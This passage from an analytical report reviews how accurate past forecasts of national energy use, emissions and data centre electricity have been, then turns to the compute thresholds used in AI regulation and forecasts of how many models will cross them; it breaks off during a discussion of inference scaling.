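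Splitting the total was still useful because it showed how poor EIA's forecasts of intensity were, which an analyst who checked only the energy total would have missed. Intensity mattered for policy in 2002, when the Bush administration set a target for carbon emissions per unit of GDP.

Errors in different sectors can also cancel out. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found that EIA's five-year forecasts from 1982 to 1998 overestimated total energy use by an average of only 0.1 per cent, although they were 5.9 per cent too high for industry and 4.5 per cent too low for transport. The 0.1 per cent average is also small because overestimates in some years offset underestimates in others. O'Neill and Desai's average, which ignores the direction of errors, is about 2 per cent for five-year forecasts. Neither study found that the forecasts had improved over two decades.

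O'Neill and Desai warn that the errors might not keep cancelling. They cite Hans Landsberg, who helped make an energy projection in 1963 and reviewed it in 1985. Landsberg found that the projection's accurate figures had almost always come from large errors that offset one another, and cautioned that "errors can also be compounding".

### After the errors stopped cancelling

The errors compounded. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the outlooks from 1994 onwards with data up to 2021. Projections of total energy use were off by 9.2 per cent on average and too high 81 per cent of the time. Projections of energy intensity were off by 11.7 per cent on average and too high 96 per cent of the time. Projected GDP growth was too high 61 per cent of the time. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018), the average errors were 8.2 per cent for energy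 use and 9.1 per cent for intensity. The averages combine short and long horizons, so they probably rose partly because more long-range projections could be checked by 2022.

EIA's tables also show how the errors combined in individual outlooks. The next table shows these errors for three outlooks, ten years after the first year each one covers. The GDP error is calculated from projected and actual growth rates, and dividing it out of the energy error gives the intensity error.

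| Outlook | Year projected | GDP | Energy intensity | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2005 | −10% | +12% | +0.1% |
| 2004 | 2013 | +15% | +4% | +20% |
| 2009 | 2018 | +6% | −4% | +2% |

The 1996 outlook forecast total energy use in 2005 almost exactly, although its GDP was far too low and its intensity far too high, the reverse of the pattern that O'Neill and Desai found. The 2004 outlook overestimated GDP by about as much as the outlooks of the 1980s had, but it also overestimated intensity, so its total was 20 per cent too high. On the earlier assumption about GDP and energy use, this GDP error should have made intensity about 7 per cent too low, so other errors must have raised it by about 12 per cent. The link between GDP and energy use therefore cancels part of a GDP error fairly reliably, but the near-perfect totals also needed luck.

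EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the newest review, replaces the tables of percentage errors with charts and a data file, so the 2022 averages are the latest EIA has published in that form. It again finds that energy use grew more slowly than projected and has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. EIA attributes this to both GDP and energy intensity. GDP grew more slowly after the 2008 financial crisis and fell in the pandemic. Intensity fell because production shifted towards less energy-intensive work and because Congress and regulators introduced new efficiency rules.

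EIA's central projection assumes that current laws stay unchanged, but new laws have usually reduced energy use. Some of the overestimate therefore comes from this assumption, not from poor modelling.

### Emissions scenarios, factor by factor

Climate researchers make the most explicit use of the full Kaya identity, which splits emissions into population, GDP per person, energy intensity and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of energy). *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) tested the baseline (no climate policy) scenarios behind the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessment reports. For each factor, the researchers subtracted the observed 2005–2017 growth rate from the scenario's rate.

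Emissions grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the older scenarios and 73 per cent of the newer ones. The factors differed a great deal:

- Population growth was accurate.
- Growth in GDP per person was too high in every region in the newer scenarios, and in most scenarios for every region except Asia in the older ones.
- Energy intensity was about right for the world, but too high for rich countries and too low for the Middle East, Africa and Latin America.
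- Carbon intensity was slightly too high in almost every region.

GDP per person was the main source of the error. The forecast of world energy intensity was about right, so it did not offset the GDP error, which passed through to emissions. Regional errors in energy intensity cancelled out in the world figure. Burgess and colleagues suggest this may be partly because companies moved energy-intensive production from rich countries to poorer ones. Such a move raises intensity in the poorer countries and lowers it in the rich ones, but may change the world figure very little.

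The financial crisis explains only some of the GDP error. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 nearly eliminates the error for rich countries but makes little difference in most other regions. The comparison is slightly mismatched because the scenarios' growth rates run to 2020 and the observations stop in 2017.

### Forecasts from before and after the oil crises

Forecasters did not anticipate slower growth after 2005, and they had missed earlier changes too. *Room for Improvement*, by Laitner, DeCanio and colleagues, reviews American forecasts since the 1960s. Forecasts from that decade typically put US energy use in 1970 at about 63 exajoules (EJ, each about 278 TWh). Actual use was 72 EJ, so they were 12 per cent too low, even though Landsberg judged that they had got GDP right.

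Forecasts from the 1970s erred in the other direction and by much more. Fourteen projections made from 1974 to 1977 for the year 2000 averaged 150.7 EJ, 43 per cent above the actual 105.1 EJ. All 14 were too high, by 2 to 87 per cent.

Two of the studies published a case that continued past patterns beside one that assumed more efficient use of energy:

| Study | Case | Projection for 2000 | Error |
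|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Project | Historical growth | 197.0 EJ | +87% |
| Energy Policy Project | Technical fix | 130.8 EJ | +24% |
| ERDA-48, a federal energy plan | Historical base | 174.6 EJ | +66% |
| ERDA-48 | Improved end-use efficiency | 129.2 EJ | +23% |

In both studies, changing one factor brought the projection much closer to actual energy use than extending past trends did. This is the clearest evidence for decomposition in the national record, but the efficiency cases described policies that the government might adopt, and nobody presented them as the most likely outcome. A forecaster in 1975 with the right factors still had to choose the right case.

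Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), whose review O'Neill and Desai summarise, concluded that forecasters before 1980 had underestimated the importance of surprises such as the oil embargoes and the efficiency gains that followed. All 14 projections came out after the embargo of October 1973, when oil had risen from $3 or $4 a barrel to between $12 and $15, so the forecasters knew about the price shock but misjudged how far households and companies would respond to it.

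Modellers then corrected for that response but made two new errors. Laitner and colleagues describe five studies from the early 1980s that came within about 5 per cent of actual energy use in 2000 but overestimated energy prices by up to several hundred per cent. The modellers thought that only very high prices would hold demand down. Prices fell, but demand stayed down because technology saved energy much faster than they had assumed.

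### Comparisons with simple methods

None of these evaluations compares the split forecasts with a simple extension of the trend in total energy use, so they don't show which was more accurate. EIA's tables allow a rough comparison. Nineteen outlooks, from 1994 to 2012, include a projection for ten years past their first year, and that date has now passed. The table compares these projections with two simple rules, using EIA's current figures for past energy use. One rule assumes that energy use stays at its starting level. The other extends the growth of the previous ten years. EIA's table of actual use starts in 1993, so the growth rule can be applied only to the last nine outlooks.

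| Outlooks | EIA projection | No change | Growth of the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1996 | 1% | 10% | – |
| 1997 to 2003 | 14% | 3% | – |
| 2004 to 2012 | 11% | 3% | 8% |

EIA's model did far better than the no-change rule while energy use was still growing and far worse once growth had stopped. The growth rule was more accurate than EIA in seven of the nine outlooks where both are available, but it also overestimated energy use in all but one of them. For example, EIA's 2004 projection for 2013 was 20 per cent too high, and the growth rule's was 13 per cent too high.

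This is weak evidence for simple methods in general. The nineteen forecasts overlap, so they amount to one long episode in one country. EIA also had to leave out laws that had not yet passed, while past growth already included the effects of earlier laws. The no-change rule looks good because growth happened to stop, and nobody knew in 1997 that it would.

Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, studied 12 utilities in the western United States that had published long-term plans between 2003 and 2007. Most forecast household and commercial demand by multiplying the number of customers by use per customer, and they used a different method to forecast each factor. They often asked large industrial customers directly about their plans.

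By 2014, 11 of the 12 utilities had overestimated the growth of electricity use. Over the whole period, the errors ran from 2 per cent too low at NorthWestern Energy to 19 per cent too high at Portland General Electric. The utilities had expected growth of 1.6 per cent a year on average, but actual growth averaged about zero. Assuming no growth would have given a more accurate growth rate for ten of them, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 1.7. Carvallo and colleagues do not test a trend line, and one fitted to the 1990s might have done no better than the utilities.

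More detailed methods helped only a little. Carvallo and colleagues found that utilities with more complex models made smaller errors, but error did not fall steadily with complexity. By their ratings, the three utilities with the most complex models had an average error of 4 per cent, the five in the middle 10 per cent, and the three with the simplest models 7 per cent. In the later journal article, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018) call the correlation mild and trace much of the error to the utilities' assumptions about economic growth, an input to both simple and complex models.

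The utilities were also slow to revise their forecasts. Avista, which serves the north-western United States, expected sales to grow by 2.1 per cent a year in its 2005 plan and 2.0 per cent in its 2007 plan. In its 2009 plan it acknowledged the recession but assumed that it would end by 2011, and still projected growth of 1.7 per cent. Its electricity use shrank slightly between 2005 and 2014. Population researchers call this slowness to revise assumptions "assumption drag", and it affects decomposed forecasts through whichever factor the forecaster is reluctant to revise.

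### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters can also use past errors to decide how wide a range to publish, since ranges based on their own judgement have tended to be too narrow. Laitner and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Shlyakhter and others, which checked about 180 of EIA's projections for 1990 from each of three outlooks. The actual value fell outside EIA's published range about 70 per cent of the time, and about half the time it was more than twice as far from the central projection as the edge of the range. In its 1996 outlook, EIA projected that energy use in 2000 would be between 98.0 and 102.8 EJ, but actual use was 105.1 EJ.

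Since at least 2018, EIA has published the standard deviation of its past forecast errors at each horizon, using a method from Kaack, Apt, Morgan and McSharry's *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017). For total energy use, the standard deviation rises from 2.3 per cent one year after an outlook's first year to 8.0 per cent ten years after it. The method improves the range around a forecast but does not test whether a decomposed forecast is more accurate than a trend.

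The 8.0 per cent standard deviation does not include bias, so anyone using it also has to allow for that. The 19 ten-year projections were too high by 10.5 per cent on average. A range of 8 per cent either side of EIA's projection would have contained the actual value 8 times out of 19, compared with about 13 for a normal distribution centred on the projection.

Shifting the range down by 10.5 per cent would have fixed this only if the bias had lasted. O'Neill and Desai found that the outlooks of the 1980s and 1990s tended to be too low, so correcting the 2004 outlook for that bias would have made it less accurate.

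### What carries over to AI

The small errors in national forecasts don't carry over to AI-focused data centres, because national energy use changes slowly. EIA's 2004 outlook projected growth of about 1.7 per cent a year, but energy use stayed flat, which produced the 20 per cent error. For AI-focused data centres, growth was 50 per cent last year, while the IEA's central projection is about 25 per cent a year. Measured in logarithms, this gap is roughly ten times as large as the one in EIA's outlook, and it would make a 2.5-fold difference by 2030 if it persisted.

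National energy use also has more inertia than AI energy use. EIA explains that it can project energy use more accurately than prices because cars, appliances and industrial machines are expensive and last a long time, so demand changes gradually. AI servers last about five years in Smith and colleagues' model, so nearly every server that will run in 2035 has yet to be built, and a ten-year forecast of AI electricity can't rely on existing equipment.

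Solar and wind power are a closer comparison for AI electricity use, because both started small and grew fast. EIA's projections of total electricity sales were off by 7.4 per cent on average, while those of solar generation were off by 46 per cent and those of wind by 29 per cent. The solar and wind projections were both too low at least 80 per cent of the time. Costs fell faster than EIA had assumed, and Congress kept renewing tax credits that EIA had to treat as expiring. EIA points out that errors in a small, fast-growing series look large as percentages. AI electricity use is also such a series, and its forecasters face similar surprises in cost and policy.

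Some of the national experience applies to AI. National forecasters got population right and economic growth wrong, which suggests that the number of AI users will be easier to forecast than the amount of work each user generates. The warning about correcting only one factor also applies to use-based forecasts. An analyst who replaces an old figure for energy per query with Google's latest one, but doesn't update the number and length of queries, may remove an error that was offsetting another.

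Past forecasts have been both too high and too low, so the direction of their errors is a poor guide to future ones. Forecasters overestimated GDP growth in the IPCC scenarios, the utilities' plans and most of EIA's later outlooks, but the energy forecasts of the 1960s and the solar forecasts of the 2000s were too low. In most of these cases, forecasters assumed that recent conditions would last longer than they did. Growth in AI electricity use has not yet slowed sharply, so it is unclear whether its forecasters do the same.

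EIA has 19 ten-year projections that it can check against actual outcomes, along with the GDP growth assumed in each. AI forecasters could start a similar record now by publishing their total each year with the value they assume for every factor.

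## How forecasts of data centre electricity have performed

Forecasts of data centre electricity use have often been wrong by a factor of two or more within a few years, a far larger error than EIA made in forecasting national energy use ten years ahead. Most were too high until about 2015, and most since then have been too low. A forecast's error can be expressed as its ratio to the best later estimate, so 2 means the forecast was twice that estimate and 0.5 means it was half.

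### Three forecasts that were too high

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of American electricity within a decade. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies, lists this first among the past projections that forecasters should learn from. By 2010 US data centres used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. That figure isn't directly comparable with the forecast, which also counted PCs and other equipment. But for the forecast to be right, all other computing would have had to use about 24 times as much electricity as data centres did.

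Congress commissioned the next major forecast. In 2007 Richard Brown and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than double their use in 2000. They projected five scenarios to 2011 from the number of servers and the power each one drew. In *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025) later asked of this period, "Another doubling by 2011?" A doubling would have meant about 122 TWh, 1.8 times the roughly 68 TWh of actual use in 2011 implied by growth rates in Berkeley Lab's earlier report by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016).

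The error came from one factor, the number of servers. Brown and colleagues assumed it would keep growing as it had since 2000, but the financial crisis cut sales, and companies began to use virtualisation, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. Annual growth in shipments fell from 15 per cent in 2000–2005 to 5 per cent in 2005–2010. The scenario closest to actual use in 2010 was one that assumed better operation of existing equipment.

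The third forecast, by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler in 2015, had the longest influence. Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* traces most of the extreme figures in circulation to this paper or its successors. Andrae and Edler multiplied expected data traffic by the electricity needed per unit of data, and assumed efficiency would improve each year. Their method is a use-based decomposition because it has separate factors for use and efficiency, though energy researchers usually call it extrapolation.

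The forecast's highest figure for worldwide use in 2020 was 1,200 TWh. Mytton considers only two later estimates for that year credible, 196 and 400 TWh, which differ mainly in how they treat cryptocurrency mining and how much work they assume had moved to the cloud. The forecast's figure was three to six times as high as these estimates. Its highest figure for 2030, 8,253 TWh, is nearly nine times the IEA's current projection.

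### Why electricity use hardly grew from 2010 to 2018

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) drew on new data about the equipment in use and found that data centres worldwide used 205 TWh of electricity in 2018, 6 per cent more than the 194 TWh they used in 2010. By 2020 many people had believed that this use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

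Demand for computing grew enormously over the same years. According to Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, who worked on the study, internet traffic to and from data centres rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. The number of compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. An identity shows what absorbed that growth:

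electricity = compute instances × servers per instance × equipment electricity per server × PUE

| Factor | 2018 level as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 |
| Servers per instance | 0.2 |
| Equipment electricity per server | 1.08 |
| PUE | 0.75 |
| Total electricity | 1.06 |

The third factor is the residual in the identity, and it includes storage and networks. Measured in logarithms, running more instances on each server provided about 85 per cent of the offsetting effect, and lower site overhead provided the rest. Companies could put more work on each server because processors improved, virtualisation spread and work moved to very large data centres that keep their machines busier. Electricity use per terabyte of storage fell almost tenfold, so 26 times the capacity needed only about 2.6 times the electricity.

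Forecasters who overshot had mostly predicted the growth in demand correctly but underestimated the gain in efficiency. Energy per compute instance fell by about 20 per cent a year. An analyst in 2010 who correctly predicted the 6.5-fold growth in instances but assumed that energy per instance would fall by 10 per cent a year would have forecast 543 TWh for 2018, 2.6 times too high. Even assuming a fall of 15 per cent a year would have given 344 TWh, 1.7 times too high. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, explain that forecasts based on traffic or investment capture what pushes energy use up but lack the technical detail to capture what holds it down. A trend fitted to total electricity from 2010 onwards would have avoided the error, because the total already included the efficiency gains.

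Masanet and colleagues then erred in the opposite direction. They projected 210 TWh for 2023 by continuing current trends, and argued that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant while demand for computing doubled again. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centres used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023, so the ratio of projected to estimated use is between 0.55 and 0.7. Company accounts also indicate that the projection was too low. The electricity use of the four largest operators rose from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023, and roughly 80 per cent of the 2023 figure went to data centres. Those four companies alone therefore added more than ten times the increase projected for the whole world. The projection was conditional, however, and Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that AI might begin to outpace efficiency gains during the decade.

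### What the published estimates rest on

Published estimates in these years did not reach a consensus. *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022) collected 258 estimates from 46 publications dated 2007 to 2021. The table gives the range of its worldwide estimates, excluding five above 2,000 TWh.

| Year estimated | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 189 TWh | 198 TWh | 273 TWh |
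| 2020 | 196 TWh | 299 TWh | 1,200 TWh |
| 2030 | 146 TWh | 848 TWh | 1,929 TWh |

The median forecast for 2030 is 11 per cent below the IEA's current projection of 950 TWh. All of these publications came out before ChatGPT, so if the IEA is right, the median will have been nearly correct for the wrong reasons.

Mytton and Ashtine also traced the 676 sources behind the estimates. Only 31 per cent were peer-reviewed. Broken web links affected 11 per cent, and 10 per cent of citations gave too little detail to find the source. Estimates that look independent often share inputs, since 43 per cent of the publications cited the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and 30 per cent cited the network equipment maker Cisco. Papers also reused each other's assumptions. Andrae and Edler adapted scenarios from a 2013 paper that tied energy use to network traffic, and the French think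 tank The Shift Project reused their method in a 2019 report that newspapers quoted widely. But when people began working from home in the pandemic, network operators saw traffic jump without a matching rise in energy use.

Kamiya and Coroamă graded the studies they reviewed. Those with the lowest grade all extrapolated from indicators such as traffic, and they estimated worldwide use in 2023 at 480 to 2,000 TWh. Studies graded "high" ranged from 210 to 440 TWh, a factor of two, even though the year had already ended. The grades partly reflect the method, so they are not an independent test of it. The review's total of data from 60 of the largest operators is a more independent check, and it falls within the range of the highly graded studies and far below most of the others.

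### Three Berkeley Lab reports on the same years

Equipment-based estimates also change after publication. The table compares figures, in TWh, from Berkeley Lab's 2016, 2024 and 2026 reports on US data centres.

| Year | 2016 report | 2024 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 | 58 | – |
| 2018 | about 72 | 76 | slightly lower |
| 2020 | 73 | at most about 106 | slightly lower |
| 2023 | – | 176 | slightly lower |
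| 2024 | – | a range, with 192 near the bottom | 192 |
| 2028 | – | 325 to 580 | 464 |

The 2016 report's figure for 2018 is an interpolation between 2014 and 2020. The 2024 report's figure for 2020 is calculated from the average growth rate between 2018 and 2023, about 18 per cent a year. It is probably too high because growth was accelerating.

On these figures, the 2016 projection was close for 2018, with a ratio of 0.95, but only because two errors offset each other. The starting level was 21 per cent too high, and the projected growth was far too low, at 4 per cent over six years against an actual 31 per cent in the first four. By 2020 the ratio had fallen to about 0.7, and actual use was above every scenario in the report.

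Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* attributes the miss to the rise of AI servers with power-hungry accelerators. These servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, which explains a little over half of the growth in server electricity from 2014 to 2023. Conventional servers supplied the rest, doubling from about 30 to nearly 60 TWh. They probably mattered more in the first years, since total use had already risen by 18 TWh by 2018, when AI servers were still a small part of the stock. The forecast was therefore wrong about both the number of servers and the average power of each one. A fall in PUE from 1.6 to 1.4 offset some of the growth. The 2016 forecast used shipment data obtained from IDC in late 2014, about three years before AI servers began to matter.

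The 2014 figure was revised partly because newer data showed slightly fewer shipments and more servers in small company data centres, where they did less work and drew less power. The 2016 team had also assumed that the power of the largest servers would keep growing through 2020 at its 2000–2007 rate of 7 per cent a year, but manufacturers never shipped machines that drew so much. Although the forecast was based on equipment, part of its error came from extrapolating this trend.

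Berkeley Lab's early figures for the 2024 report were much less accurate. A preview that the researchers showed at an industry conference in April 2024 put demand at 275 TWh for 2022, 375 TWh for 2024 and as much as 500 TWh for 2026 (Hedreen 2024). Eight months later the final report put 2023 at 176 TWh, so the preview had overestimated 2022, a year already past, by a factor of more than 1.5. The 2026 update puts 2024 at 192 TWh, so the preview's forecast for that year was 2.0 times the updated estimate. Shehabi had warned at the time that projections beyond 2022 could be off by 100 TWh or more, and the 2024 forecast was off by 183 TWh.

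Smith and colleagues attribute the latest reductions to lower reported shipments of AI chips in 2023 and 2024 and to new assumptions about how much power inference servers draw. Their projection for 2028 is still in the middle of the 2024 report's range, although the forecast for total server shipments in 2028 has risen by 20 per cent and the forecasts for accelerators have fallen.

### Forecasts made since 2022

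The IEA's 2025 edition started from data centre electricity use of 415 TWh worldwide in 2024 and projected about 950 TWh for 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures gives about 476 TWh for 2025. The IEA now estimates that use grew 17 per cent that year to 485 TWh, so the ratio of forecast to estimate is 0.98. Extending the previous five years' growth of 12 per cent a year would have given 465 TWh, a ratio of 0.96. One year of data is not enough to show which method forecasts better.

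An earlier IEA projection for the United States also had offsetting errors. In early 2024, the IEA put US data centre electricity use at 200 TWh in 2022 and projected almost 260 TWh in 2026. Berkeley Lab's figures imply less than 176 TWh in 2022 and about 234 TWh in 2025. If use grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it will reach about 285 TWh, and the IEA's 2026 figure will be about 9 per cent too low even though its 2022 figure was too high.

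EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a clear recent example of trend extrapolation, projects US data centre electricity use from 2023 at four constant growth rates: 3.7, 5, 10 and 15 per cent a year. The lowest rate came from a financial projection for the industry that predated ChatGPT. Applying the four rates to Berkeley Lab's figure of 176 TWh for 2023 gives 189 to 233 TWh for 2025. The estimate of 234 TWh for 2025 is already slightly above EPRI's highest scenario.

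In a 2023 paper, Alex de Vries made forecasts from both queries and equipment. The estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query may have been reasonable that year, but it is 7 to 12 times the estimates for 2025. De Vries also calculated that the AI servers Nvidia might ship in 2027 would use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full power. AI-focused data centres already used 155 TWh in 2025. That total includes cooling and other equipment, but the server forecast was clearly too low.

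RAND's projections for 2027 and 2030 cannot be checked yet, but its figure for 2025 can. RAND put capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of that year and expected 10 GW of additions. If sites drew 70 per cent of their capacity, this implies about 96 TWh, or 0.6 times the IEA-based figure. The estimate was low because RAND's starting capacity was too low. AI-focused sites used about 103 TWh in 2024, which implies about 17 GW of capacity at the same rate. Their electricity use then grew by half in 2025, while RAND expected capacity almost to double.

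Few of Epoch AI's trends can be checked yet, and the best available check is on compute. The trend line for the largest AI data centre, fitted to records up to May 2026, was about 1.4 times too high by early December.

### Scores by method, horizon and period

The table lists the ratios for electricity. For comparison, it also includes a simple rule that extends Berkeley Lab's US totals at the growth rate of the previous four or five years.

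| Forecast | Method | Forecast | Later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, from 2005 | Trend | US 2010: 103 TWh | 67 TWh | 1.5 |
| 2007 report, if use had doubled again | Equipment | US 2011: 122 TWh | 68 TWh | 1.8 |
| Simple rule, from 2014 | Trend | US 2018: 60 TWh | 76 TWh | 0.8 |
| Andrae and Edler (2015), highest | Use | World 2020: 1,200 TWh | 196–400 TWh | 3–6 |
| Berkeley Lab's 2016 report | Equipment | US 2020: 73 TWh | at most 106 TWh | about 0.7 |
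| Simple rule, from 2018 | Trend | US 2023: 107 TWh | 176 TWh | 0.6 |
| Masanet and colleagues (2020) | Equipment | World 2023: 210 TWh | 300–380 TWh | 0.55–0.7 |
| De Vries (2023), per query | Use | 3 Wh | 0.24–0.42 Wh in 2025 | 7–12 |
| De Vries (2023), servers | Equipment | World AI 2027: 85–134 TWh | 155 TWh in 2025 | below 0.9 |
| Simple rule, from 2023 | Trend | US 2025: 246 TWh | 234 TWh | 1.05 |
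| Berkeley Lab preview (April 2024) | Equipment | US 2024: 375 TWh | 192 TWh | 2.0 |
| EPRI (2024) | Trend | US 2025: 189–233 TWh | 234 TWh | 0.8–1.0 |
| RAND (2025) | Trend | World AI 2025: 96 TWh | 155 TWh | 0.6 |
| IEA (2025) | Equipment | World 2025: 476 TWh | 485 TWh | 0.98 |

Use-based forecasts have the worst record in both periods. In the 2010s, equipment-based studies gave by far the best estimates of how much electricity data centres were using at the time, which is why they prevailed over the traffic-based forecasts. Their forecasts, however, were about as accurate as the simple rule's. Masanet and colleagues' forecast of 210 TWh for 2023 is almost exactly what results from extending the slow growth of 2010 to 2018.

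Since 2022, trend extrapolation has been slightly more accurate than equipment models over one or two years, provided the forecaster chose a recent trend. The simple trend rule was 5 per cent too high for 2025, while the preview of Berkeley Lab's equipment model was out by a factor of two. But Berkeley Lab replaced that preview within eight months, the IEA's equipment model was as accurate as any trend, and three of EPRI's four growth rates were too low.

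The large errors come from two sources. One is a wrong starting level, as in the Berkeley Lab preview and RAND's figure for 2025, which causes errors at any horizon. The other is a change in the growth rate, which causes larger errors the further ahead the forecast reaches. US data centre electricity grew by nearly 14 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 4 per cent from 2005 to 2010, 1 per cent from 2010 to 2014, 7 per cent from 2014 to 2018 and 18 per cent from 2018 to 2023. Neither trend extrapolations nor equipment models predicted the slowdown after 2005 or the acceleration after 2016.

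Researchers broadly agree that forecasts should look no more than about five years ahead. Shehabi thinks that chip orders and buildings under construction can support a forecast for three or four years, and that anything longer is "anyone's guess". Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead, and Fan, Wilson and colleagues note in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that few studies do. Past forecasts suggest that even three years can be too long when the growth rate is changing, as with the projection for 2023 that Masanet and colleagues published in February 2020.

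These comparisons cover very few cases. The forecasts overlap in time, they span only one slowdown and one acceleration, and researchers who worked at or with Berkeley Lab produced four of them. The outcomes are also estimates, mostly from equipment models. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) lists IDC as the source of its data on both installed equipment and how operators run it, and Berkeley Lab buys shipment data from the same firm. If IDC has miscounted servers, the forecast and the outcome will both be wrong in the same direction, and the ratio between them will still be close to 1. Berkeley Lab cut its figure for 2014 by 17 per cent, which shows how large such errors can be. Ratios between about 0.8 and 1.2, which include most of those for 2025, are therefore too close to 1 to rank one method above another.

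Metered data would allow firmer checks on forecasts. In 2022, Ireland's statistics office began publishing data centre electricity use from the records of the company that runs the local grid. Metered use rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020, and most of the rise came in years when Masanet and colleagues' estimate of worldwide use was nearly flat.

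## What the forecasts can support in compute governance

Few governments have metered data like Ireland's, but many already make decisions that depend on how much computing AI companies do. Compute governance is the regulation and oversight of the chips, data centres and computing used to build and run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning for it. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in secret, but training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a site that draws enough power for outsiders to detect it. Officials can also count chips, and because only a few companies make them, a government can stop a buyer from getting them.

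Officials need forecasts to decide where to set a limit, how many staff to hire or how much grid capacity to build. These decisions depend on different factors, and the forecasts are much better for some factors than for others.

### Legal thresholds and the number of models above them

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. Lighter duties start at 10²³ FLOP. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, after the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

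President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that set the US federal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws use the same threshold and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

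A regulator has to know roughly how many models will cross the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this with a decomposition:

1. They project all computing used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case.
2. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent.
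4. They draw models at random within each size band until they have used up its compute, and count those above the threshold.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, for all models released by the end of each year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
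| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The growth rate in the first step is a judgement. One source implied 3.4-fold growth a year and another 6.3-fold, and Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight. Over four years the two rates differ 12-fold. The count would differ by much less, and it is less sensitive to compute than most electricity forecasts are. A tenfold rise in the threshold, which has about the same effect as a tenfold fall in compute, only halves the 2028 figure from 165 to 81.

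For the EU, the forecast implies about 32 new models above the threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement started. Some models will fall outside the Act because their developers don't sell them in Europe, but even at the low end of the range, each staff member would have several models to follow by 2028.

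The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites Epoch AI's count for May 2026: three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Three is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. But Epoch AI had already counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ in April 2025, and the number of released models can't fall, so the two counts must use different criteria. The three largest models are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None is from Google or Anthropic, although Ostrovsky puts recent training runs by leading developers at around 10²⁶ FLOP, so the count probably misses models whose developers publish no figures. Kumar and Manning's ranges did contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but that is a weak test because they used data from the same years to set the forecasting model's parameters.

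Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far smaller than the largest. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest in about 17 months. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to National Law Review. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest model. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around those numbers, but the rule would release older models from supervision even if they were still dangerous.

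### When inference does the work of training

Training thresholds assume that training compute determines what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this is becoming less true, because developers can also improve results by letting a model do more computing each time someone uses it. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

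effective size = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

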